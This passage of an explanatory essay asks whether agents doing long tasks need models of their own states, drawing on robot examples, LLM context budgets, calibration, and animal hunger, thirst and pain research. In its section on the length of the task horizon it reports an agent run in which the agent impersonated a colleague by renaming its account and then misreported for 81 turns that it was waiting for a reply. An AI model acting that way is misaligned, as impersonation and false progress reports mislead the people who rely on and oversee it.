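# Does Competent Long-Horizon Agency Require a Model of One's Own Internal States?

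## What would it mean for an agent to model its own internal states?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that acts, observes the results and uses them to adjust what it does next. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) uses roughly this definition, which fits a foraging bird or a warehouse robot as well as a language model that writes and runs code. Some agents take on long-horizon tasks, in which many dependent steps, or many hours of work, lie between the start and the result. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) calls a task long-horizon when its outcome depends on retaining information, keeping track of dependencies or recovering from problems over repeated interactions. It sets no minimum number of steps.

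During a long task, the agent's own condition starts to matter. The agent can run out of energy, act on a belief it has poor grounds for, or attempt something it cannot do. An internal state is any condition of the agent that affects what it can achieve. Must an agent that is good at long tasks contain a model of such states, or can it rely on sound habits, feedback from the world and outside instruments instead?

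The idea that an agent must model its own internal states has a long history. W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), described an organism as a system that survives by keeping a few "essential variables", such as body temperature and blood glucose, within bounds. *Life-Inspired Interoceptive Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous and Adaptive Agents* (Lee, Oh and colleagues, 2023) builds on his proposal and argues that artificial agents should have such variables too.

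### A robot with two routes

A delivery robot at a junction must choose between two routes to its charging station. The long route is 12 km and passes three customers, and the short one is 5 km and passes one. The robot's camera shows the same street whether its battery is at 80% or 20%. A full battery carries the robot 40 km. At 80% it can drive 32 km, so it should take the long route. At 20% it can drive only 8 km, so the long route would leave it stranded 4 km from the charger.

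Suppose the two charge levels are equally common, and a stranded run counts for nothing because someone has to fetch the robot and its parcels. A robot that chooses from the camera image alone has to treat both cases alike. It averages 1.5 deliveries a run if it always goes long, one if it always goes short, and something in between if it tosses a coin. A robot that also reads its charge averages two. The best camera-only strategy therefore achieves a quarter less than is possible, a shortfall known technically as regret. A better camera would not help, because an image of the street doesn't show the robot's charge.

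However, the robot could perform perfectly without holding any information about its charge. The operator could charge the battery to full before every run, so that it is never at 20% at the junction, or a dispatcher could monitor the battery by radio and send the robot a route. If the robot instead counted the kilometres since it last charged, that count would be a crude battery gauge.

### Which states are at issue

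Lee and colleagues distinguish internal from external states by how the states behave. Body temperature, for example, has its own dynamics, and the weather affects it only through a boundary, the skin. Because the distinction is functional, an agent without a physical body can have internal states if it has variables of its own that the outside world influences selectively.

Resources are the clearest case. When an animal's glucose or temperature drifts too far, it stops exploring and looks for food or shelter. It can do this because of interoception, the nervous system's sensing and interpretation of the state of the body. A language model's comparable resource is space in its context window, the maximum amount of text it can take into account at once. This space is measured in tokens, chunks of text that are often a word or part of one. Anthropic's developer documentation, Claude Platform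 Docs' *Context windows*, lists a window of one million tokens for the company's recent models and 200,000 for the others. Instructions, documents, tool results and the model's own output all use up this space.

*BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an agent's internal budget, which is the tokens it uses, from its external budget, which is the money, time and stock its actions commit. The external budget is a borderline case of an internal state, because the agent can look up a bank balance like any other fact about the world, but an empty account ends the job just as an empty battery would.

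Uncertainty is another internal state an agent might model. A deer that cannot tell whether a sound is wind or a predator stops and listens. A language-model agent may or may not have learned the fact it is about to rely on, and its internal activity can differ between the two cases. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes work by Ferrando and colleagues, who found internal features that distinguish names a model recognizes from names it does not. When the researchers altered those features, the model made things up more or less often.

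It is harder to say whether limits of ability count as internal states. A cat on a wall judges whether it can make the jump, and a coding agent has to judge whether it can repair a program. Ability is more stable than a battery's charge, which drains during the day. A language model's skills, for example, change mostly when its developers retrain it or give it different tools. Knowing one's limits therefore often means knowing general facts about oneself.

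A language model on its own only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies tools, memory, clocks, limits and checks. Van Duijn and colleagues treat the agent as the model and the harness together. If the harness keeps a running count of tokens, that count is part of the agent under their definition, whereas for the model alone it is an external measurement that the model may or may not have access to. People who disagree about whether an agent "knows" its own state sometimes disagree only about what to include in the agent.

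### Four grades of relation to one's own state

"Modelling one's own state" can mean anything from a very thin relation to a demanding one. It helps to grade them.

1. The state affects the agent. The robot slows as its voltage drops. A language model becomes less accurate as its context fills, an effect that Claude Platform Docs call context rot. A stone warms in the sun in the same sense, so nothing about self-knowledge follows.
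2. The agent carries a signal that varies with the state. The robot has a battery gauge. The features that differ between known and unknown names are a signal of this kind.
3. The agent predicts how the state will change and uses the prediction in choosing what to do. The robot works out that 12 km will cost 30 points of charge and turns the long route down at 20%. Lin and colleagues ask for the equivalent from language-model agents: at every step, a lower and an upper bound on the tokens still needed, or a declaration that the task is out of reach.
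4. The agent can report the state. The robot transmits "20 per cent" to the depot.

A self-model, in the strict sense, requires prediction, but an agent can do a good deal with a current signal alone. For example, a robot might follow a fixed rule to take the short route whenever its charge is below 30%. It predicts nothing, yet at the junction described above it achieves a perfect score of two deliveries per run. Using a current signal to guide action is self-monitoring, and a thermostat does the same for a room. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) makes a similar distinction between a thermometer, which only registers a state, and a closed loop, which detects a mismatch and corrects it. The paper also requires that the agent learn its target, whereas a thermostat's target is set by a person.

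The fixed rule fails when the task changes. If the same robot is given a new 25 km route when its battery is at 50%, the rule permits the trip, but the charge lasts only 20 km and the robot gets stranded. A robot that predicts its energy consumption needs no new rule for the new route, and this flexibility is the main attraction of a self-model.

Reporting and the other grades can occur separately. Animals predict without being able to tell anyone, and a gauge can transmit a number that nothing in the robot uses. Language models can write fluent sentences about their own internal states that those states did not cause. Even a correct report may not show that a model has special access to its own state. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) discusses an experiment by Comsa and Shanahan on sampling temperature, the setting that makes a model's choice of words more or less random. A model that had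 just written a sentence could correctly identify its own temperature, but so could a different model given the same prompt and sentence.

The first model therefore showed no sign of privileged access, which is information a system has about its own state that an observer of its inputs and outputs lacks. A hungry person has privileged access to their hunger before they show any sign of it. "Introspection" is best kept for a self-report that the internal state itself causes and that the agent has not inferred from outside evidence. An agent can often be competent without privileged access or introspection. The robot needs the right figure for its charge, but it can make its deliveries just as well if the depot also has that figure.

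### Live readings and general facts

To predict how far it can travel, a robot needs two kinds of knowledge about itself. One is its range on a full battery, say 40 km, which the manufacturer can store in its memory at the factory. The other is its current charge, say 20%, which it has to measure when it makes the prediction. Multiplying the two gives 8 km.

Two of Anthropic's older models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, receive both kinds of information as plain text. A line at the start gives the total window of 200,000 tokens, and a line after each tool use gives the number of tokens used and remaining, such as 35,000 and 165,000. Claude Platform Docs also state that no other Claude model gets these messages, although developers can give some of those models an explicit token budget for a task.

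Much of what researchers call self-knowledge in language models consists of stored facts. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites models that were trained on examples of insecure code and could then state that they write insecure code, although nobody had trained them to say so. That generalisation is true, but it gives the model no information about the line of code it is writing. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes using "introspection" for access to one's internal states and "self-modelling" or "self-knowledge" for facts about how one would behave. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) defines a self-modelling task as one in which a model reports a property of its own behaviour that an outside observer can measure. A model might pass such a test using stored facts alone.

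### Scoring what an agent believes about itself

A battery gauge can be checked against the actual charge, but uncertainty and ability have no true value to check against on a single occasion. Researchers therefore collect many forecasts and score them together. Suppose an agent gives itself an 80% chance of success on each of ten tasks, then succeeds at five. Its calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and actual frequencies, is poor because its forecasts implied eight successes. This is overconfidence, the usual direction of error when language models state their confidence in words.

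The same ten forecasts are all equal, so they don't separate successes from failures. The ability to separate them is called discrimination and is usually measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Every pair is tied here, so the AUROC is 0.5, the same as random guessing.

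If the agent instead forecasts 90% for the five tasks it will complete and 70% for the five it will fail, its average forecast is still 80% and it is still overconfident, but its AUROC is a perfect 1.0. An engineer could use this agent by passing every task with a forecast below 80% to a person. If one of the failures had received 95%, it would outrank all five successes, so five of the 25 success-failure pairs would be in the wrong order and the AUROC would fall to 0.8. Discrimination matters more for choosing which tasks to hand over, while calibration matters more for deciding whether a task is worth its risk at all.

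### Why the horizon matters

An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time has about a 37% chance (0.99 to the power of 100) of finishing, without an error, a job of 100 steps that each depend on the ones before. At 99.9% per step, the chance is about 90%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) rearranges the formula to give the longest job an agent can finish with success rate *s* when its reliability per step is *p*, which is ln(*s*)/ln(*p*) steps. For a 50% success rate, that is 69 steps at 99% reliability and 693 at 99.9%, so an agent that makes a tenth as many errors can do a job about ten times as long. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) describes the same pattern in working time as a half-life. An agent with a 50% chance of getting through Monday's work has a 25% chance of getting through both Monday's and Tuesday's.

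The formula assumes that every step carries the same independent risk and that the agent never corrects a mistake. Neither assumption holds in general. Sinha and colleagues gave models a plan and all the numbers they needed to keep a running sum over many turns, then planted errors in the record of earlier turns. The more errors they planted, the worse the models did on later turns, except for models that reasoned at length before answering.

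We also can't infer the risk per step from a curve of success against task length. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the pooled curve can make risk appear to fall as the work goes on, even when the risk within each task is constant or rising. This happens because hard tasks fail early, leaving the easy ones.

Correcting errors makes an agent much more likely to finish a long task. If an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time can also notice nine out of ten of its errors and repair them before they do damage, its effective error rate drops to 0.1% per step. It then completes 100 steps 90% of the time, with no more skill than before. If it catches only half its errors, it completes them 61% of the time.

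Wang and colleagues consider a version in which repair takes time. At each step, a run without an error has a 3% chance of picking one up, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing for good. About one run in ten is still going after 100 steps if errors are never repaired, compared with about six in ten if an error has a 25% chance of being repaired at each step. These probabilities are illustrative, but the paper also describes a real run in which the chance of repair was effectively zero. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

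This arithmetic is the same however the agent notices its errors. It can notice them through outside feedback, such as a failed software test, or through an internal signal, such as low confidence in a step, which can come before any result is in. The compounding of errors is therefore a strong argument for detecting them but only a weak one for a self-model. The internal signal has its clearest advantage when outside feedback comes too late to use, as with the robot that gets clear feedback only once it is stranded 4 km from the charger.

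### Three senses of "require"

"Long tasks require a self-model" could be a claim of strict necessity, meaning that no possible agent could do them as well without one. Establishing this claim requires a proof with explicit assumptions, and a single working counterexample refutes it. For example, the robot whose operator charges it before every run refutes the claim that all competent delivery robots must track their charge.

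Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, points out that the classical results in control theory show that an agent *can* act optimally by keeping an internal estimate of its situation, but leave open whether it must. His own theorems aim to show that it must. Roughly, an agent that treats two histories as the same when they call for different bets must incur regret, as the robot does at the junction. He also notes that no such theorem can show that an agent must draw a distinction that its goals never test.

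A weaker claim is that real agents need a self-model because they have limited memory, training and hardware. In principle, a robot could act without a model of anything by using a vast table that lists the right action for every possible history of camera images and kilometres driven, but nobody could build that table. Testing whether agents need a self-model in practice means comparing many different designs, with and without one, under the same limits. If all the successful designs have a self-model, that is good evidence for the claim, though not proof, because someone may yet find an alternative that works within those limits. The prevalence of body-sensing among animals is evidence of this kind.

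The weakest claim is that a self-model is useful, and one fair experiment can support it. If fitting the gauge raises a robot's deliveries from 1.5 to two per run, the gauge is useful for that robot on those streets. That result doesn't show that the robot needs the gauge. Unplugging the gauge from a robot that learned to drive with it shows only that this robot had come to depend on it. To find out whether the robot needed the gauge, an engineer would have to retrain it from the start without one, with the same amount of training, and see whether it learns to count kilometres instead.

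## How do animals use information about the state of their own bodies?

Animals face the delivery robot's problem throughout their lives. A mouse has to find food before its energy runs out and water before its blood becomes too salty, and a field looks the same to it whether or not it has eaten. Biologists have traced the signals involved from the stomach wall to the cortex, and over the past decade or so they have recorded them in mice that are free to eat and drink. The recordings show a lot of anticipation. Some of it looks like prediction of the animal's own state, but some requires only the ability to keep time.

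### From the stomach wall to the cortex

Interoception starts with receptors in the tissues. Some respond to stretch in the stomach, the bladder and the large arteries, and others to temperature, damage or chemicals such as oxygen. The vagus nerve carries signals from the heart, lungs and gut straight to the brainstem. Signals about pain, temperature and the state of some organs enter the spinal cord instead, where cells in its outermost layer, lamina I, pass them upwards. Hormones and salts can also act on the brain directly, because in a few places the blood reaches neurons sensitive to them.

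Most of the vagus nerve's sensory fibres end in the nucleus of the solitary tract, a cluster of brainstem cells that combines signals from different organs and drives reflexes. When a person stands up and their blood pressure dips, circuits there speed up the heart within seconds, without involving the cortex. Other signals go to the hypothalamus, which controls hunger, thirst, temperature and many hormones, or to the thalamus, which relays them to the cortex. The insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, maps the body's condition in detail. Part of it becomes active when people attend to sensations from their stomach. The anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, receives much of the same information and seems to link it to motivation and effort.

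Thirst involves several of these stages at once. *The organum vasculosum of the lamina terminalis and subfornical organ* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2023) describes two small structures near the front of the brain whose cells detect when the blood has become too salty. Their signals reach the insular and cingulate cortex, which produces the feeling of thirst. The signals also reach the cells that release vasopressin, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain water, but the person is not aware of this effect.

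Most bodily regulation is unconscious in this way. In one standard test, people judge whether a series of tones coincides with their heartbeats. Usually only about 35% do better than chance, although everyone's brainstem is adjusting their heart rate the whole time. The brain carries a good signal of the state (grade 2) and uses it, but the ability to report the state (grade 4) is weak or missing. Another common test asks people to count their heartbeats without touching their pulse. Someone who knows how fast hearts usually beat can score well without feeling anything, and tests of language models have the same kind of flaw.

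### Correcting a deficit and preventing one

Homeostasis, in its simplest form, works like a thermostat. A variable drifts from its set point, a sensor registers the error, and the body corrects it. In 1988, Peter Sterling and Joseph Eyer proposed a different model, which they called allostasis. As *Stratodynamics* recounts, they pointed out that many of the body's variables don't stay near a constant value. Cortisol rises before waking, blood pressure rises before exertion, and the body can release insulin at the smell of food, before any glucose has entered the blood. On this view, the brain predicts what the body will need and changes the target in advance.

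An animal can sleep longer if it drinks before it is short of water. Suppose a mouse loses one unit of water an hour during a 12-hour sleep, and a shortage of eight units makes it thirsty enough to wake. If it drinks only to correct existing shortages and falls asleep in balance, it will wake after eight hours. If it drinks five extra units beforehand, it will be only seven units short after 12 hours and can sleep through.

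Those figures are invented, but real mice do much the same. *Clock-driven vasopressin neurotransmission mediates anticipatory thirst prior to sleep* (2016) found that mice drink more in the last hours before their sleep period, even though they have no physiological need for water then. Mice that could not have the extra drink were significantly dehydrated near the end of their sleep. The brain's master clock, the suprachiasmatic nucleus, causes the extra drinking by releasing vasopressin onto thirst neurons at that time of day. The mice drank early when the researchers used light to trigger the release early, and they did not drink extra when the researchers blocked the release at its usual hour.

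This is a standard example of allostasis, but the mouse doesn't have to predict anything. Its clock can trigger the behavior at a time set by natural selection. A robot with a timer that sends it to the charger at nine every evening would also avoid running out of power overnight, without measuring or predicting its charge. Acting before a need arises is therefore poor evidence for a self-model until we know what triggers the action.

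Physiologists still argue over whether allostasis is a new idea. *A Copernican Approach to Brain Advancement* reports Sterling's position that it should replace homeostasis, and his critics' reply that Claude Bernard and Walter Cannon, who founded the older theory, knew that bodily variables vary. Many researchers now speak of "reactive" and "predictive" homeostasis instead. The dispute is mostly about terminology, since hardly anyone doubts that the brain produces anticipatory behaviour.

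### Hunger neurons that fall quiet before the first bite

A small group of cells in the hypothalamus, called AgRP neurons after a protein they make, drives hunger. Switching them on makes a well-fed mouse eat voraciously. Researchers long thought that these neurons tracked the body's energy levels slowly, by responding to hormones and nutrients in the blood.

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Sensory detection of food rapidly modulates arcuate feeding circuits*, tested this view by recording the neurons in awake mice. They gave the neurons a protein that glows more brightly when the cells are active, and measured the glow through an optical fibre. When they put a pellet of ordinary food in the cage of a mouse that had fasted overnight, the signal began to drop at once, with a time constant of about 20 seconds, and was down 37% after five minutes. On average, 96% of the drop happened before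 the mouse took a bite. A rubber stopper of similar size had little effect, as did the pellet when the mouse had already eaten.

The size of the drop also depended on what the mice were offered. Peanut butter lowered the signal by 54% in fasted mice and by 24% even in fed ones. When the mice could see and smell the peanut butter but not eat it, the signal still fell by 39% within two minutes. Peanut butter hidden under the cage, which they could only smell, lowered the signal by 12%, and this drop disappeared within eight minutes. Nobody tested sight alone, so these results don't show that seeing food is enough. When Chen and colleagues removed the food after two minutes, the signal rose again, but more than ten times as slowly as it had fallen.

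The mouse's energy reserves were the same just before and just after the pellet arrived, so these results don't fit the idea that the neurons work like a fuel gauge. A car's gauge that behaved this way would swing towards full when the driver pulled into the petrol station, and back again if the pumps were closed. Chen and colleagues conclude that the neurons anticipate the effect of the coming meal, and suggest that the drop in their activity stops the animal searching once it has found food.

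Optical fibre recordings average over many cells, which could hide differences between them. But *Arcuate hypothalamic AgRP and putative POMC neurons show opposite changes in spiking* recorded individual neurons electrically and also found changes within minutes or even seconds of a food cue. Hunger neurons fall quiet before a meal, which raises the question of how they drive the animal to eat it. *Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* proposes that their activity before food appears continues to promote eating afterwards. Thirst neurons have no such lasting effect. Stimulating them for an hour before water was available did not change how much mice later drank.

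The signal reflects more than the mouse's current reserves, because it depends on both the body (whether the mouse has fasted) and the world (whether food is within reach, and how rich it is). The early drop could mean that the mouse predicts its own future state, but a learned or inborn link from the smell of food to less hunger would produce the same curve, provided that fasting strengthened the link. The recordings therefore establish grade 2, a signal that varies with the state, and are consistent with grade 3, prediction used in choosing.

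### Thirst neurons that respond before the blood changes

Water takes tens of minutes to reach the circulation and change the composition of the blood, but a thirsty animal drinks about the right amount and stops long before then. *Thirst neurons anticipate the homeostatic consequences of eating and drinking* (Zimmerman, Lin and colleagues, 2016) explains how, using recordings of thirst neurons in the subfornical organ, one of the two salt-sensing structures described above. The researchers kept five mice from water overnight, which raised the neurons' activity, and then let them drink. The activity began to fall at the first lick, dropped substantially within a minute and held steady whenever the mouse paused. The mice stopped drinking as the activity returned to baseline. Blood samples from other mice showed no change in plasma concentration five minutes after they got their water back.

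The thirst neurons did not respond to the sight of water, unlike hunger neurons, which respond to food out of reach. Several hundred licks at an empty bottle did not change the thirst neurons' activity either. They responded to some property of liquid in the mouth, and cold water lowered their activity more per lick than warm water did. Cold, dry metal in the mouth also lowered it, so cooling may be why sucking ice relieves thirst so quickly.

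For about a minute, drinking salt water quietened the thirst neurons just as fresh water did, but then their activity rose again. Zimmerman and other colleagues reported in 2019 that changing the saltiness of the gut alone was enough to alter drinking, which suggests that the gut checks the estimate made in the mouth. When hungry mice ate dry food, their thirst neurons became active from the start of the meal and levelled off within 15 minutes, before the blood had grown saltier.

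The kidneys also receive an early signal. *Predicting changes in osmolality* (Yang, Wang and Oka, 2021) describes two circuits that adjust vasopressin release during eating and drinking, again before any detectable change in the blood.

This is better evidence for grade 3 than the hunger recordings are. Thirst neurons combine information about the current state of the blood with an estimate of how the last few mouthfuls will change it, and the result determines when the mouse stops drinking. However, this prediction is very narrow. It concerns one variable over less than an hour, and a fixed conversion from mouthfuls to expected change, with a correction from the gut, would explain it. There is no evidence in the data that a mouse could use the same estimate to decide whether to cross a dry field tomorrow.

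### What happens when the food disappears

In *A hypothalamic circuit for anticipating future changes in energy balance*, Walker, Lowenstein and colleagues (2025) studied the opposite case, in which an animal expects to eat and can't. They removed the food from mice at lights-out, when mice normally eat most. Activity in the hunger neurons rose within an hour, although levels of ghrelin, insulin and leptin, the hormones that usually signal an energy shortage or surplus, had not yet changed significantly.

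To find out what the neurons were responding to, the researchers trained mice to poke their noses into a port for each small food pellet, then stopped delivering the pellets. The mice poked rapidly at first and gradually gave up. Hunger-neuron activity rose as the poking declined, and it jumped after individual pokes that brought no food. Cells in the paraventricular nucleus of the hypothalamus responded sooner, and silencing them delayed the rise in hunger-neuron activity by nearly two hours.

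Walker and colleagues speculate that the mouse's "awareness" that food is unavailable drives the response, and in the 2026 journal version they describe the input as cognitively processed information about context. But a simpler mechanism could explain the experiments. A running tally of failed attempts to find food, which fades with time, would also rise over the first hours of a fast. It would predict an energy shortage quite well, because an animal that keeps failing to find food will soon be short of energy, but it is information about the world, not the body.

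Time of day matters as well. *Acute and circadian feedforward regulation of agouti-related peptide hunger neurons* (2025) describes a daily rhythm in hunger-neuron activity that peaks when mice usually start to eat. The rhythm continued when the researchers fed mice at a constant rate through a tube into the stomach, so meals were not causing it. It disappeared when they destroyed the brain's master clock.

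With all these inputs, the hunger signal reflects how urgently the animal should look for food more than how much energy it has stored. For a foraging animal, that is probably the more useful quantity. The signal also affects how much the animal eats. In *A food-sensitive olfactory circuit drives anticipatory satiety*, Bulk, Schmehr and colleagues (2025) stimulated a pathway that carries information about food smells from the olfactory bulb to a region called the medial septum. Stimulating it just before a meal made lean male mice eat less, but had no such effect in mice that had become obese on a rich diet.

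### Reward as the reduction of a need

A hungry mouse still has to learn how to get food. Reinforcement learning, the standard theory of learning from reward, usually takes the reward as given, so a food pellet might be worth one point whether the animal is starving or full. *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability* (Keramati and Gutkin, 2014) instead derives the reward from the state of the body.

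Their theory describes the body by a list of variables *h*, such as glucose and temperature, each with a set point *h*\*. The drive *D* measures how far the body is from all its set points together:

*D* = (Σ |*h*\* − *h*|ⁿ)^(1/*m*)

The reward for an outcome is how much it reduces the drive (*D* before minus *D* after). The exponents *n* and *m* determine how steeply the drive grows with distance, and the theory matches animal behaviour when *n* > *m* > 1. If *n* = 4 and *m* = 2, the drive for a single variable is the square of the deficit.

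Suppose a seed supplies two units of energy. An animal six units short of its set point has a drive of 36. Eating the seed leaves it four units short, with a drive of 16, so the reward is 20. For an animal only two units short, the same seed reduces the drive from 4 to 0, so the reward is 4. The hungrier animal gets rewards of 20, 12 and 4 from three seeds in a row, and −4 from a fourth, which overshoots the set point. With *n* = *m* = 1, every seed up to the set point would give either animal a reward of 2.

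Animals need some estimate of how food will affect their bodies, since digestion is slow. Keramati and Gutkin propose that taste and smell provide it. Their model reproduces an old experiment in which thirsty animals learned to peck a key for water in the mouth but not for the same amount of water delivered straight to the stomach. The model also suggests that saccharin is rewarding because its taste leads animals to expect energy they don't get.

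If animals value later rewards less than sooner ones, by a factor γ below 1 for each step of delay, then pursuing reward and keeping the body stable turn out to be the same goal. Adding up the discounted rewards *r* and rearranging gives

*r*₀ + γ*r*₁ + γ²*r*₂ + … = *D*₀ − (1 − γ)(*D*₁ + γ*D*₂ + γ²*D*₃ + …)

The starting drive *D*₀ is fixed, so an animal can collect more reward only by making the later drives smaller. Without discounting, total reward would depend only on the first and last states, so an animal that nearly starved and then recovered would collect as much as one that never went hungry.

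A learner of this kind can learn to act before a need arises without forecasting the need. Keramati and Gutkin model an experiment in which animals received the same cue each day before an injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the drop in temperature disappeared, because the cue had begun to trigger warming in advance. On the ninth day the cue came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent that could either warm up or do nothing learned the same response from reward alone.

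### What planning adds

Forecasting its own state can nevertheless change an animal's decision. For example, the animal that is six units short of energy can eat a two-unit seed where it stands, or use one unit crossing a ridge to eat a six-unit meal on the other side. Let γ be 0.9.

| Option, and how the animal values it | First step | Second step, discounted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eat the seed here | 36 − 16 = 20 | 0 | 20 |
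| Cross the ridge, valuing the meal at present hunger | 36 − 49 = −13 | 0.9 × (36 − 0) = 32.4 | 19.4 |
| Cross the ridge, valuing the meal at hunger on arrival | 36 − 49 = −13 | 0.9 × (49 − 1) = 43.2 | 30.2 |

An animal that values the meal by its present hunger stays where it is. If it instead predicts that it will be seven units short by the time it arrives, it crosses the ridge and ends up one unit short instead of four. This fully meets grade 3, because the animal predicts how its state will change and how that will affect the result of its action.

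An animal could also make the right choice from habit. If it had crossed the ridge many times when it was six units short, it would have learned that crossing is worth about 30 in that state, and it would only need to sense its current hunger to look up that value. Keramati and Gutkin's theory covers both kinds of animal. In their basic model, the agent stores a value for each action in each combination of internal and external state. In a second version, the agent learns what each action brings and calculates the reward from its present state. When something is new, such as a larger meal or a degree of hunger the animal has never felt at that spot, the planning agent can recalculate immediately, while the habitual one has to learn again.

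Recent recordings support the idea that need sets the value of food, but they don't show whether animals are planning or acting from habit. In *Need-selective gating of dopamine neuron cue responses by real and virtual hunger*, published in December 2025, switching on the hunger neurons of five well-fed mice raised the share of food trials they performed correctly from 22% to 65%. It also strengthened the response to food cues in dopamine neurons, which are central to learning from reward. In October 2026, *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding* reported that artificial hunger boosted the dopamine response to familiar food but not to a plastic tube. Chocolate-flavoured pellets that were new to the mice produced a modest response on the first day and a much larger one after the mice had eaten some. So hunger amplifies a value the animal has already learned.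 That value could come from a forecast of what the pellet will do for the body or from the memory of how good the last one was.

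## What goes wrong when animals and people lose track of their own state?

Recordings from hunger and thirst neurons show that animals have signals about their own condition, but not how badly the animals would do without them. To find that out, we need cases where the signal is missing. Researchers have removed such signals for a few hours at a time in cyclists, rats and monkeys, and a few people are born unable to feel pain. In each case we need to check whether the underlying skill survives, because if a drug also made a rat worse at telling smells apart, we couldn't learn from its mistakes what it gains from knowing how sure it is.

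### Cyclists with less feedback from their legs

During hard exercise, acid and other by-products build up in a muscle, and thin nerve fibres signal this to the spinal cord and brain. Amann and Dempsey came to suspect that cyclists use these signals to pace themselves, as they explain in *When fatiguing cycling muscles complain, the brain insightfully responds!*. In 5 km time trials, riders went more slowly at simulated altitude, where muscles tire sooner, and faster when they breathed pure oxygen, but their leg muscles were equally fatigued at every finish.

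To test the idea, the researchers had to block the signals from the muscles. A local anaesthetic in the lower back did this, but it also weakened the nerve commands to the legs, which slowed the riders. In 2009 the researchers instead injected fentanyl, an opioid, into the fluid around the lower spinal cord, where it dampens the signals from the muscles without weakening the commands to them. Eight competitive cyclists rode the time trial both with fentanyl and with a placebo.

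On fentanyl, the riders set off too fast. *Is the End-Exercise Potentiated-Twitch Decrement a Regulated Variable?* (2026), a review of research on muscle fatigue, reports that electrical activity in their thigh muscles was 12% higher over the first half of the race and that their early power output also rose. Acid then built up in their muscles and power dropped in the second half, although the brain was still driving the legs hard. The riders finished in about the same time as with the placebo, but their muscles were much more fatigued and they had trouble walking afterwards. Physiologists measure this kind of fatigue by stimulating the muscle electrically and recording how forcefully it twitches. In experiments that also took muscle samples, twitch force fell by 52% with fentanyl and by 31% without it.

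Over 5 km, at least, the finishing times don't support Amann and Dempsey's conclusion that feedback from the muscles is necessary for optimal performance. The riders paced themselves badly and finished without the reserve of strength that good pacing leaves. This didn't worsen their times in a race lasting a few minutes, but it would matter a great deal to a rider with another stage that afternoon, or to an animal that had to flee straight after a hunt.

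Some of the extra fatigue may have a different cause. When seven men cycled at a fixed power until exhaustion, fentanyl cut their time from 8.7 minutes to 6.8, even though the task involved no pacing decisions. The same nerve fibres also drive a reflex that helps raise breathing and blood flow during exercise. Besides removing some information, the drug may have blocked this reflex and left the muscles with less oxygen.

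The block was also partial, because fentanyl acts only on pathways sensitive to opioids. *Lactic acidosis* (2025), another review, reports that riders on the drug rated their effort as lower early in the exercise but not at the end. *No Critical Peripheral Fatigue Threshold during Intermittent Isometric Time to Task Failure* disputes Amann and Dempsey's further claim that the brain keeps muscle fatigue below a critical threshold, based on repeated contractions of the thigh muscles. The pacing result doesn't depend on that claim, but it doesn't show that riders forecast their fatigue, because a rule such as "ease off when your legs burn" needs only a current signal.

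### People who feel no pain

Cyclists given fentanyl have only a few hours to adapt to the loss of feedback before the drug wears off. If they had always ridden without feedback, they might have learned to pace by the clock. People with congenital insensitivity to pain, a rare inherited condition, have never felt pain. They are a fairer test because they have had their whole lives to find substitutes.

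Many people who can't feel pain accumulate injuries. *Mutant SCN9A Susceptible to Charcot Neuroarthropathy in a Patient* describes a 42-year-old man who often bit his fingers at age one. At ten, he repeatedly broke bones without pain and burned himself without knowing it. After he started smoking, he often burned his fingers on lit cigarettes. By his thirties, the injuries had added up, and several of his joints were swollen, unstable and deformed. He could tell hot from cold, so he had some information about what the cigarettes were doing to his skin, but that evidently wasn't enough to make him drop them in time.

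*Conservative Treatment or Surgical Treatment* (Yu, Tu and colleagues, 2020) describes a child who had five painless leg fractures in two years. *Spectrum of neuropathic skeletal injuries in children* (2025) reviews ten children treated at two Paris hospitals between 2010 and 2024, six of whom were insensitive to pain. Such injuries typically follow minor knocks and go unrecognised, and they can lead to severe disability if untreated.

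It is harder to say how much of this damage comes from the missing signal. Case reports describe patients who came to doctors injured, so they probably under-represent people who avoid injury. The genes involved also affect more than pain. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain Syndrome With Hidrosis in a 17-Year-Old Female* (2025) describes one form, caused by mutations in the gene NTRK1, in which people cannot sweat and have cognitive impairments, either of which could contribute to injuries. People with another form generally have normal cognition.

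According to *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity*, everyone with the NTRK1 form, or with the SCN9A form that the 42-year-old man had, will have at least one destroyed joint by their mid-teens and several after the age of 20. None of the patients with mutations in a third gene, PRDM12, seemed to have significant joint destruction of this kind, although they feel no pain either. Nobody has explained this exception, but the absence of pain may not be enough to destroy a joint. Mouth injuries are still common in the PRDM12 form, and unexplained burns, bruises and fractures are typical of the condition as a whole.

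### Rats that could no longer tell when to give up

Knowing how sure you are helps you decide how long to persist. Lak, Costa and colleagues (2014), in *Orbitofrontal Cortex Is Required for Optimal Waiting Based on Decision Confidence*, trained rats to sniff a mixture of two odours and go left or right depending on which was stronger. The mixtures ranged from an easy 80:20 to an impossible 50:50. If the rat chose correctly, a drop of water arrived after an unpredictable delay of between half a second and eight seconds. If it chose wrongly, no water came, and the rat had to decide when to give up and start again. The researchers withheld the water on 10–15% of correct trials to see how long a rat would wait when it was right.

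A rat should leave once the water it can still expect at the port, per second, falls below what it could earn elsewhere. From this, Lak and colleagues derived the best waiting time:

waiting time = τ × ln[ *C*/(1 − *C*) × (1 − κτ)/(κτ) ]

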